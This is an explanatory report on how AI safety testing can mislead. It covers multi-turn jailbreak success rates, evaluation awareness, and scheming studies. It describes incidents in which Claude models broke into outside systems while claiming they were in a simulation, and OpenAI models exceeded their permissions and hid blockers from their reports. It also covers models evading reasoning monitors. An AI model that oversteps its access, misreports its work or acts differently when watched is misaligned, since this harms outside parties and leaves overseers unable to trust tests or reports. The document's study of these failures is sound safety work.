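Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite were equally vulnerable to single-prompt attacks, but attacks in conversations succeeded eleven times as often against Grok as against Nova. GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite when tested with single prompts, but less safe when tested in conversations.

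Part of the increase for most models could come simply from having more chances to fail. A model that fails 3.6% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on single prompts, would fail at least once in five independent attempts about 17% of the time, which is close to its actual rate in conversations. The match may be a coincidence, since the prompts differed and repeated attempts at the same goal are rarely independent. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives 13%, about half the rate Cisco measured, so an attacker who adapts may explain more of its increase.

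More chances can't explain why all three Amazon models did better in conversations, so the two tests must differ in more than length. Cisco reports that failures on single prompts were concentrated in a few types of attack, and the Amazon models may have been especially weak against those. To measure the effect of length alone, Cisco would have had to use the same goals and types of attack in both tests.

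Cisco also ran only about 97 conversations per model on average, so small differences between models may be due to chance, though the large ones are not. Cisco has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need protection outside the model, because it sells products that protect AI systems from attack. It tested models rather than finished products, which often have extra filters. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told Help Net Security that such filters "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

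A model's settings can affect the result as much as the length of the test. The attack success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when reasoning was switched on. If a developer tests only with reasoning on but lets customers switch it off, some customers will use a configuration that was never tested.

In its November 2026 recommendations, Anthropic also objects to relying on single prompts. According to Ryan, it warns that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". The Indian newspaper Business Standard describes one of its examples, in which a user claims to be helping a widowed relative find a partner. Each question could be innocent on its own, but together they reveal a plan for a romance scam. Testing the questions separately could not detect this, no matter how many were tested.

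Anthropic's solution is to have one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. If the tested model gives an inappropriate answer at any point, the whole conversation fails. Suppose a model has 100 conversations of ten answers each and gives 20 inappropriate answers, all in different conversations. Its violation rate is 2% of answers but 20% of conversations, so anyone setting a 5% target needs to specify whether it applies to answers or conversations.

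Simulated users have drawbacks too. A conversation can develop differently each time, so two checkpoints never get quite the same test, and a developer needs more conversations to detect a small improvement. The score also depends on how skilful the simulated user is. *SEAS* showed that a target model can resist almost all attacks from one attacker and still fail against most attacks from a better one.

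This weakness has the broadest evidence from recent commercial models of any in this section. Cisco's earlier study of eight open models found the same tendency, with attacks succeeding two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts.

### Measuring ability instead of safety

Some safety benchmarks measure whether a model knows what is harmful, which depends on general ability. A more capable model will usually score higher on them, even if its developer has done nothing to make it behave more safely. Presenting such a gain as progress in safety is called safetywashing. SC Media notes that Cisco uses the word more broadly, for the risk of relying only on single-prompt tests.

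Microsoft's Phi-3 report contains a good illustration. Among its safety benchmarks is ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can detect hate speech. Set beside the share of unsafe XSTest prompts that each model refused, the scores were:

| Model | Parameters | ToxiGen score | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.764 | 75.0% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 0.827 | 96.5% |
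| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 0.855 | 79.0% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.677 | 4.0% |
| Gemma | 7 billion | 0.572 | 95.5% |

Among the Phi-3 models, the ToxiGen score rises steadily with size, while refusals do not. Mistral was better than Gemma at detecting hate speech, so it would have done better against a target based on ToxiGen. But it refused almost none of the unsafe prompts, while Gemma refused nearly all of them. Microsoft similarly warns that scores on DecodingTrust, another collection of tests in the report, reflect how well a model detects harmful content rather than what it writes.

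Greater ability can also make a model behave worse. DeepSeek's model did badly in *AutoRed*, and Diao and colleagues suspect that its skill at following instructions made it easier to misuse. So a more able model can get a higher or lower safety score, depending on the tasks in the benchmark.

To check whether a higher safety score merely reflects greater general ability, a developer can plot the safety scores of many models against their ability. Suppose that, across existing models, each 10-point gain in ability goes with a 4-point gain in the safety score. The developer would then expect a new model that gains 20 points in ability to gain 8 points in safety. If it gains 9, only the extra point might come from the new safety training, and that could easily be noise.

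A benchmark that correlates strongly with ability can still be useful, because some safe behaviour requires ability. Meta found that larger Llama 3 models were better at distinguishing attacks from borderline requests, and users benefit from that whatever its cause. For a decision about release, it may not matter whether a lower violation rate came from safety training or from a better base model, but a developer needs to know the cause to judge whether the safety training works or to plan on using it for the next model.

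This problem is also smaller within a single series of fine-tuning rounds, because the model's general ability changes little between checkpoints. It can't explain the gains in Chen and colleagues' main study, where scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods. The problem is larger in comparisons between generations of models, since ability and safety training usually change together. The Phi-3 figures come from small models released in 2024 or earlier, and today's far more capable models may already score so well on tests like ToxiGen that the tests can no longer distinguish between them.

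## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

Even a broad set of tests gives a misleading violation rate if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". It undermines a stopping rule because the measured rate can reach the target while the rate in use does not change.

### How recognition alone can meet a target

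A model's violation rate in any setting is a weighted average:

violation rate = q × (rate when the model takes the situation for a test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

Here q is the share of situations that the model takes for tests. It is high in testing if the model is good at spotting tests, and low in real use if the model rarely mistakes a genuine request for a test.

Suppose a model breaks the policy on 0.5% of harmful prompts when it thinks it is in a test and on 8% when it does not. Another round of training leaves both rates unchanged but makes the model better at recognising tests:

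| Setting | Share taken for tests (q) | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test before the round | 40% | 5.0% |
| Test after the round | 80% | 2.0% |
| Real use, before and after | 5% | 7.6% |

A developer with a 2% target would stop fine-tuning here, although nothing has improved for users. Testing with 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would only measure the 2.0% more precisely.

The gap between real use and the test is the difference in q multiplied by the difference between the two rates, or 0.75 × 7.5 = 5.6 percentage points. The gap is zero if the model can't tell tests from real use, or if it behaves the same way in both. The formula also applies to a model that behaves worse when it thinks it is being tested, perhaps because it expects no real consequences. In that case, the danger is that the model mistakes real situations for tests.

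### Reasoning about the test or reacting to its form

Some models infer that they are being tested and act on that conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives an example in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to grade a record of o3 deliberately underperforming on another test, and warned that o3 would not be deployed if the underperformance was discovered. The model sometimes answered honestly only because it inferred that the situation was a test of its alignment.

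A model can also behave differently in tests without reasoning about being tested. Test prompts are often tidy and self-contained, and many are multiple-choice questions. If safety training uses similar prompts, the model can learn to be cautious only on inputs of that form, which is an example of mismatched generalisation.

The two causes are easy to confuse. Researchers often look for evaluation awareness with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as real use. When she rewrote real users' messages in benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests, but it classified none of the conversational test prompts as tests. After she trained it on both formats in both settings,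 it classified 7.2% of the rewritten user messages and 100% of the conversational test prompts as tests.

The usual probe had therefore learned to detect the format, though the model's activity also contained information about the setting. Neither version of the probe flagged any of the harmful prompts from HarmBench or another safety benchmark as tests. A developer relying on either version could conclude that a model never recognises safety tests. Devbunova studied only one model and did not measure whether its behaviour changed.

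In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added statement about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when they were told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real.

A model that behaved well only to pass tests would become safer when told about a grader, but not when told that the situation was real. Since both statements had about the same effect on average, most of these models were probably reacting to the serious tone. A few may still have responded to the prospect of grading, which the average might not show. Other framings made some models comply more often.

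If the model is responding to the form of the prompts out of habit, a developer can deal with this by varying that form in training and testing. That may not be enough if the model reasons about its situation, because it can pick up on other clues, such as an implausible story or a company that doesn't exist.

### A large drop in covert actions

Apollo Research's example comes from a joint study with OpenAI, published in September 2025. The researchers tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. They measured covert actions, meaning the deliberate withholding or distortion of information relevant to a task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

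They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The training used a narrow range of situations. For the tests, other researchers independently built more than 180 environments, which they grouped into 26 evaluations. Apollo Research also counted how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated:

| Measure | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
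|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Training without safety data can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. In a separate OpenAI training run aimed purely at capability, the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A developer who alternates safety rounds with other training could therefore see the safety score improve for a reason unrelated to the safety data.

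To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being evaluated and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

Awareness of being tested may not explain most of the improvement. o3's rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, but only 4.5% of its samples after training mentioned evaluation. Even if o3 would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those samples, stated awareness would account for little more than a third of the drop. For o4-mini, the same calculation gives about two-thirds. The rest must come from a real change in behaviour or from awareness that the models did not state.

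Another result suggests that the tests overstated the gain. On an internal OpenAI evaluation built to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, the same training reduced deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller drop than the roughly thirtyfold reduction in covert actions. OpenAI says the model's awareness of being tested is one possible reason, but cautions that the two measurements used different methods. The training may also have carried over less well to everyday deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code.

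### How often do models recognise tests?

The easiest method is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) says this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, citing Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety. At a rate of 80%, the calculation for o3 would no longer rule out test awareness as the whole explanation.

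Such counts can miss a lot. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe on six open models and found that all of them distinguished tests from real use internally. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's answers to test prompts showed even a weak sign of awareness. The prompts with the strongest internal signal were mostly not the ones whose answers showed such signs. But all the prompts in that comparison came from one benchmark, so the signal may have varied too little to show a clear relationship.

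Heidari and colleagues also followed two Olmo 3 models from the base model through each later training stage. The base models already had the internal distinction, and supervised fine-tuning sharpened it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that showed awareness rose from 0.5% to 3.7% at that stage. Nayan and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved models' ability to spot tests, often more than a tenfold increase in size did. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore makes it better at recognising tests before any safety round begins.

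Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, showed records of tests and of real use to 12 models and asked them which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

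A high score doesn't mean that a model will notice a test without being asked, or act differently if it does. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, provided that the question itself doesn't inflate the scores and the models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers.

Their results also show why q in real use matters. Three leading models classified many of the benchmarks as tests more than 83% of the time. But in a separate experiment, six models also classified about half of a set of real coding sessions as tests. If both figures applied to the invented model above, the gap between its scores in testing and in real use would shrink from 5.6 points to about 2.5. Asking the models whether they were seeing a test probably made them more suspicious than they would be in real use, so the true gap would be larger than 2.5 points.

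### Ways to reduce the effect

If a model behaves better because it is aware of being tested, a developer can suppress that awareness and repeat the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then ran automated audits and tests of deception and sycophancy. Anthropic also tried to estimate how often the model was aware of a test without mentioning it.

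If the violation rate rises when awareness is suppressed, the ordinary test probably made the model look safer than it is. But changing a model's internal activity can also damage it. When Heidari and colleagues made large changes of this kind to Qwen3-32B, it sometimes returned empty answers. A damaged model might commit more violations because it makes more mistakes, or fewer because it can't finish the task, so the developer should also check its performance on ordinary tasks.

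More realistic tests are another option. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write its own. The test then starts from something a user wrote, but it may still contain traces of the older model. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models looked more like real use to every model they tested, and that replacing up to the last nine messages did not remove the difference.

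A developer can also report results separately for prompts the model recognised as tests and prompts it did not. In the invented example, a test of 1,000 prompts would give 4 violations on the 800 recognised prompts and 16 on the other 200. The overall rate is 2%, but the 8% rate on unrecognised prompts is much closer to the rate in use. This method works only if the developer can sort the prompts correctly. Even then, the unrecognised prompts may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

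A developer could train a model to meet a limit on how often it recognises tests, such as the one in OpenAI's training guidelines. If the training continued until the model's reasoning no longer mentioned tests, the model might still recognise them without saying so. OpenAI's report on scheming similarly argues that reading a model's reasoning is useful only if training has not put pressure on what the model writes there.

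Heidari and colleagues report that an outside group declined to assess a frontier model for misalignment because its outputs so often referred to being evaluated that the results would be unreliable. The group appears to have been Apollo Research, since the page they cite is in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card's section on Apollo's testing.

### Incidents that the tests did not predict

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

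Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, whose actions affected 15 outside systems. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. In this case, the belief that it was being tested coincided with worse behaviour.

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents it then knew of happened because the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

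Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. Such reasoning makes a model's stated beliefs a poor guide to which situations it has recognised as tests. It would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator stopped the behaviour.

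Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. None of its tests had set a cybersecurity task with no permitted solution in an environment that showed signs of being both simulated and real. Correcting the existing scores for evaluation awareness would not have shown how the model behaves under those conditions.

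Training may be part of why the model readily assumes it is in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that concludes it is in one is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used this conclusion to excuse reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and the behaviour became less common as training went on.

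### Repeating the incident in a simulation

Anthropic then built a test around an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. It counted the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
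| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5, but no better than the two older models. Mythos 5 therefore looks like an outlier, and the table shows little sign of steady improvement across generations.

The replication was a simulation, so its rates are hard to apply to real use. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the messages it wrote while posing as people may have given the test away. A model that harms only simulated targets may be safe in practice if it can reliably recognise real ones. But Mythos 5 had called a real environment a simulation, and these results can't show that the newer models would avoid the same mistake.

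Some of the difference may come from a choice Anthropic made while training Mythos 5. It had prepared a few alignment training environments, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and another without. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake.

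In a later experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of alignment environments. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a held-out test of biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 and the checkpoint 5.2. The held-out test also used simulated scenarios, so although the training reduced biased reasoning in new simulations, we can't tell from this test how much it would do so on the real internet.

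## When a model fails a safety test, should it be trained on that test?

When a model fails a safety test, the developer has a list of prompts that drew bad answers. These prompts are useful both for training the model and for checking whether a later version has improved. Training on them makes them less reliable for checking, so the developer has to decide which use matters more.

### Four responses to a failure

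Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 500 tasks that it can't finish because of an obstacle such as a missing password. In 40 of them, the agent falsely reports that it finished, a violation rate of 8%.

The most direct response is to write an honest report for each of the 40 tasks and train the model on those reports. The violation rate will almost certainly fall when the developer repeats the test. The model may have learned to be honest about obstacles, or only to write a certain kind of report when a password is missing.

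The developer can instead look for the cause. If, for example, the scorer in reinforcement learning gave full marks to any report that claimed success, the developer can correct the scorer and repeat that stage of training without using any of the 500 tasks. If the violation rate then falls, this is better evidence of honesty, because the model was not trained on the test. But causes can be hard to find. Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's biased reasoning to a single cause.

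If an earlier checkpoint reported obstacles honestly, the developer can return to it and continue with different training. The chance of success depends on how far back they go and how much they have learned about what went wrong. Repeating the same training with new random seeds until some version passes would be another way of retaking the test.

The developer can also withhold the model. That leaves the test intact, but the money spent on training has produced nothing to release.

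Even if a developer never trains on the test, using it to compare possible fixes gradually makes it a less reliable measure of safety, as does using it to choose between checkpoints.

### Why keep a test out of training?

A model that has trained on a test will probably pass it whether or not its behaviour has improved elsewhere. Any bad behaviour that remains will probably be a kind the test doesn't detect. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects on the same grounds even to ordinary training on human ratings. He thinks it fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, which makes the remaining problems harder to find and fix.

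Most people who defend held-out tests accept some training of this kind. In online debates among alignment researchers, one researcher points out that good behaviour during training is only a stand-in for good behaviour when the stakes are high. On this view, there is no strong reason in principle to train on a model's answers but never on its written reasoning, as long as the developer keeps at least one test, and anything remotely similar to it, out of training.

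Researchers also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. If a developer trains a model hard against a new detector of bad behaviour and the detector stops finding failures, sceptics assume by default that the failures remain and the detector now misses them. They want the developer to rule this out before using the method. They worry that companies instead treat a training method as harmless until somebody proves otherwise.

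The loss can also happen gradually. A company might train on one signal to stop careless work and on another to stop cheating on programming tasks. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but after enough of them the company may have no independent way left to detect a model that is deliberately deceiving it.

### Why train on it anyway?

Neel Nanda, who studies how language models work internally, replies that all alignment training uses proxies, or imperfect stand-ins. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that look good to a person or a reward model, and supervised fine-tuning rewards answers that resemble good examples. Developers therefore have to decide which proxies to train on.

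Supporters of this view argue that training a model on several strong and varied tests may teach it the behaviour itself. A model can pass one weak test with a trick. If it has to pass tests of its answers, the files it writes and its conduct over a long task, honesty may be easier to learn than a trick that passes all three. The argument depends on the tests having different weaknesses, because ten tests that use the same judge model could all reward the same mistake.

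Keeping a test out of training also deprives the model of practice in the situations the test covers. If the only realistic tests of high-stakes decisions are held out, the model has to generalise to those decisions from much easier examples. Supporters of training on such tests compare it to raising a child, since parents don't usually avoid teaching good behaviour in some situations just to see how well their other lessons carry over. They admit that the analogy is loose. One difference is that parents can watch a child for years.

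Timing may matter too. A weak model might be unable to fake good behavior on a test that a more capable model could easily pass by faking it. If a model's values become hard to change once they form, training on the test early could do lasting good, even though the test would later be useless as a check. This is speculative, because there is little direct evidence about how well early values persist.

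Some tests are harmful to train on at any stage. Suppose a test gives a better score to models that admit fewer mistakes. An honest model that makes small mistakes will admit them and lose points, while a dishonest one can get a perfect score by admitting nothing. Training on this test would push models towards dishonesty.

The two sides are closest on what to do about scheming. Even some researchers who favour training on proxies think a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. They are more willing to train away careless work and cheating on tasks. Their critics object that this training makes the signals it targets less useful as evidence, and a developer may need those signals later to catch a schemer.

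### Filtering compared with training

In the first section's calculation, a final test raised the chance that a model was aligned from 10% to 50%, while training on the test left it near 10%. This assumed that training teaches misaligned models to pass without making them aligned. If training also aligns some of them, the gap is smaller.

Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are good. Every good model passes a certain test, and so do 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, 50 good models and 10 bad ones pass, so the chance that a passing model is good is:

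50 ÷ (50 + 10) = 83%

Now suppose the developer trains on the test until every model passes. A pass no longer gives any information, and the chance that a model is good depends entirely on how many bad ones the training improved:

| Use of the test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Models discarded | Chance a passing model is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% |
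| Training turns none of the bad models good | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Training turns half of them good | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Training turns two thirds of them good | 83 | 17 | 0 | 83% |
| Training turns nine tenths of them good | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% |

Training therefore has to turn two thirds of the bad models good to do as well as the filter. In general, if b is the share of candidates that are good at the start and f is the share of bad models that pass the untrained test, the break-even point is:

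share of bad models that training must turn good = b(1 − f) ÷ (b + (1 − b)f)

It varies widely with the quality of the test and of the candidates:

| Good at the start | Bad models that pass | Chance of a good model with the filter | Share training must turn good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 36% | 29% |
| 90% | 20% | 98% | 78% |

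A very accurate test is hard to beat as a filter. Training doesn't have to work as well to match filtering when the test is weak or most candidates are bad. But training on a weak test may also be less effective, so it could still fall short of that lower break-even point. And when only 10% of the candidates are good, a model trained just well enough to break even is probably still bad.

### What the example leaves out

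This example makes the filter look better than it should because it ignores the cost of training the discarded models. If 60 of every 100 candidates pass, the developer trains 1.7 models on average to get one that passes. If only 10% of candidates are good, the average is 3.6. The extra training hardly matters for a small model that takes an hour to fine-tune. But a company that can afford only one large training run has a 40% chance of ending up without a passing model in the first case and 72% in the second.

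Under that pressure, the company might release the model even if it fails the test. The test would then filter out nothing, and the chance of a good model would stay at 50%. Training that improved even a few of the bad models, without harming the good ones, would be better than a test the company ignored.

Suppose the developer also has a second test, which every good model and 20% of bad ones pass, and that the two tests' errors are independent. Using both as filters leaves 50 good models and 2 bad ones, so a passing model has a 96% chance of being good. Now suppose the developer trains on the first test, which turns half the bad models good, and keeps the second as a filter. Then 75 good models and 5 bad ones pass, so a passing model has a 94% chance of being good, and the developer discards 20 models instead of 48.

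This works only if the second test can still catch bad models after training on the first. If the bad models also learned tricks that let 80% of them pass the second test, 75 good models and 20 bad ones would pass, and the chance that a passing model is good would fall to 79%. The developer therefore has to consider how similar the tests are as well as which ones it used in training.

The example also treats each candidate as an independent draw. Real candidates usually come from the same team and share most of their data and methods, so if one fails, the others are more likely to fail too. A developer who learns which training ideas tend to fail and drops them will do better than one who keeps choosing from the same set of ideas. A good test may therefore be most useful on cheap trial runs, before the expensive run starts.

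Finally, the calculation only sorts models into good and bad, so it ignores differences in how dangerous the bad ones are. A bad model that fails the test openly may be less dangerous than one that has learned to pass it, because the developer at least knows the first is bad.

### Ways to train on a failure

Training on a failure can mean several things, some of which preserve more of the test than others. In the example of the false reports, the developer could:

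- penalise the model whenever a detector catches a false report;
- remove false reports from the training data without penalising anything;
- fix the tasks or the scorer so that a false report no longer earns a reward;
- write down the general principle behind the failure, such as telling the user about anything left undone, and train the model to apply it to new tasks.

The penalty puts the most direct pressure on the model to avoid detection. A false report that the detector misses goes unpenalized and may still earn the reward for a finished task. Teaching a principle with new tasks doesn't depend on the detector in the same way, so there is more reason to expect honest reports when nobody is checking. The developer could also leave the original 500 tasks out of training and use them afterwards to test whether the principle carried over to them.

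In another method, inoculation prompting, developers add an explicit instruction to produce the bad behaviour to the training prompts. If the model misbehaves, it is then more likely to associate the behaviour with the instruction than to adopt it as a general habit. The method needs no detector, because developers don't have to know which examples contain misbehaviour. Its drawback is that the instruction encourages more misbehaviour during training.

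Nanda makes a similar distinction for probes of a model's internal activity. If the developer trains the model against one fixed probe, a new probe trained afterwards will probably still work as a check. If the developer keeps retraining the probe during training, the model may develop internal activity that no probe can easily read. Retraining the probe would probably change the model's behaviour more, so a developer may have to accept a smaller change to keep the check.

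Experiments offer some support to both sides. In Chen and colleagues' study, tuning on several benchmarks improved behaviour on hidden tests, but tuning on only one mostly did not. Researchers have also found that training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its misbehaviour, although some other kinds of pressure on the reasoning seem to leave it informative. None of these experiments measured the share of bad models that training turns good, which the filter example depends on.

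### GPT-6.1 Astra: withholding the model

OpenAI faced this decision in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, a commercial model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and it did not always accurately disclose what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

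Training on the failures might have caused another problem. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and the risk of unauthorised action. Training such a model to stop and ask more often could bring back some of the laziness, just as training against harmful answers can increase over-refusal. The developer would need to measure both laziness and unauthorised action after every attempt.

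A good result on a test built from a known failure should be interpreted cautiously, as OpenAI's previous model shows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company built an evaluation based on the incident to check whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. But Mint notes that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation.

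The two tests covered different tasks, so both results can be correct. A model may have learned to stay within bounds in situations like the Hugging Face incident and still overstep them elsewhere. The 0% result is also stronger evidence if the test included many cases and the training included no similar tasks. OpenAI says the GPT-6 Astra system card has a section explaining how its alignment evaluations relate to training and what they show about generalisation. Readers need this kind of information to tell whether a test was held out or the model had been trained for it.

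OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks by repeating attacks that had worked in earlier testing periods, then running new rounds of automated red teaming with its latest attacker models. Repeating old attacks can show whether a weakness has returned, but new attacks are better evidence about weaknesses that OpenAI has not already tried to fix. OpenAI also says that its alignment improvements ranged from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning, so it had changed possible causes of failures as well as later training.

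### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

On 17 November, seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises better professional documents, cleaner code and lower costs. On a test of multi-step professional work, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra for less than a third of the cost.

GPT-6.2 Astra's record on safety is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", in which an agent hides a problem that stopped it from finishing a task. This is close to the misreporting that helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the card's overview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out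 of their reports.

So at least one kind of misreporting was worse than in the last Astra model OpenAI had released. It could still be much better than in GPT-6.1 Astra, the withheld model. The overview doesn't compare the new models with that one, though this comparison would be the most useful for judging the repair. It also doesn't establish whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra on the tests its predecessor had failed, removed a cause of the failures, or started from an earlier checkpoint.

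The comparison with GPT-6 Astra is also harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness. As thezvi argues, similar scores could mean that safety has got worse if the tests have become more misleading. In the previous section's invented example, a model that recognised 80% of the tests had a violation rate of 2% overall but 8% on the tests it didn't recognise. If an older model had the same overall rate but recognised only 60% of the tests, its rate on the others would be 4.25%. However, more signs of awareness don't prove that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

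Before the release, OpenAI also found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It responded by adjusting which high-risk requests they refuse, but according to thezvi, this only partly solved the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding detection by monitors that read its reasoning, so checks that don't rely on that reasoning are more important.

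OpenAI also changed its training conditions. It had paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident on 20 September, in which an agent that should have been offline, and was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra, reached a public chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. If the isolation works, it prevents a repeat during training, but it doesn't show what a model would do with access restored. OpenAI would still have to test that before giving the model to customers who want it to use the internet.

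### Giving some of the tests to outsiders

A developer that writes its own tests, trains the model and decides on the release will find it hard to keep any test fully separate from training. Outside assessors can help by designing tests that the training team never sees. OpenAI has used such assessors for years, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists their purposes as checking safety claims, protecting against blind spots and making risks more transparent.

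In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that give four organisations deeper access to its internal work. Depending on the evaluation, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training and test data, and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
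| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring separately, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to help with debugging and alignment |

Outsiders usually can't tell which tests a developer trained on. An assessor who can search the training data can check whether it contains tasks similar to a test, and then write new tests that differ from those tasks.

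The four projects won't all keep tests independent. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who can use its findings to change the model while it is still in training. Transluce's suggestions could lead to new tests that OpenAI then uses in development. Both projects may make the model safer, but neither would give OpenAI a test that its researchers have never seen. Apollo Research and METR could come closer to providing one if they keep some of their scenarios private.

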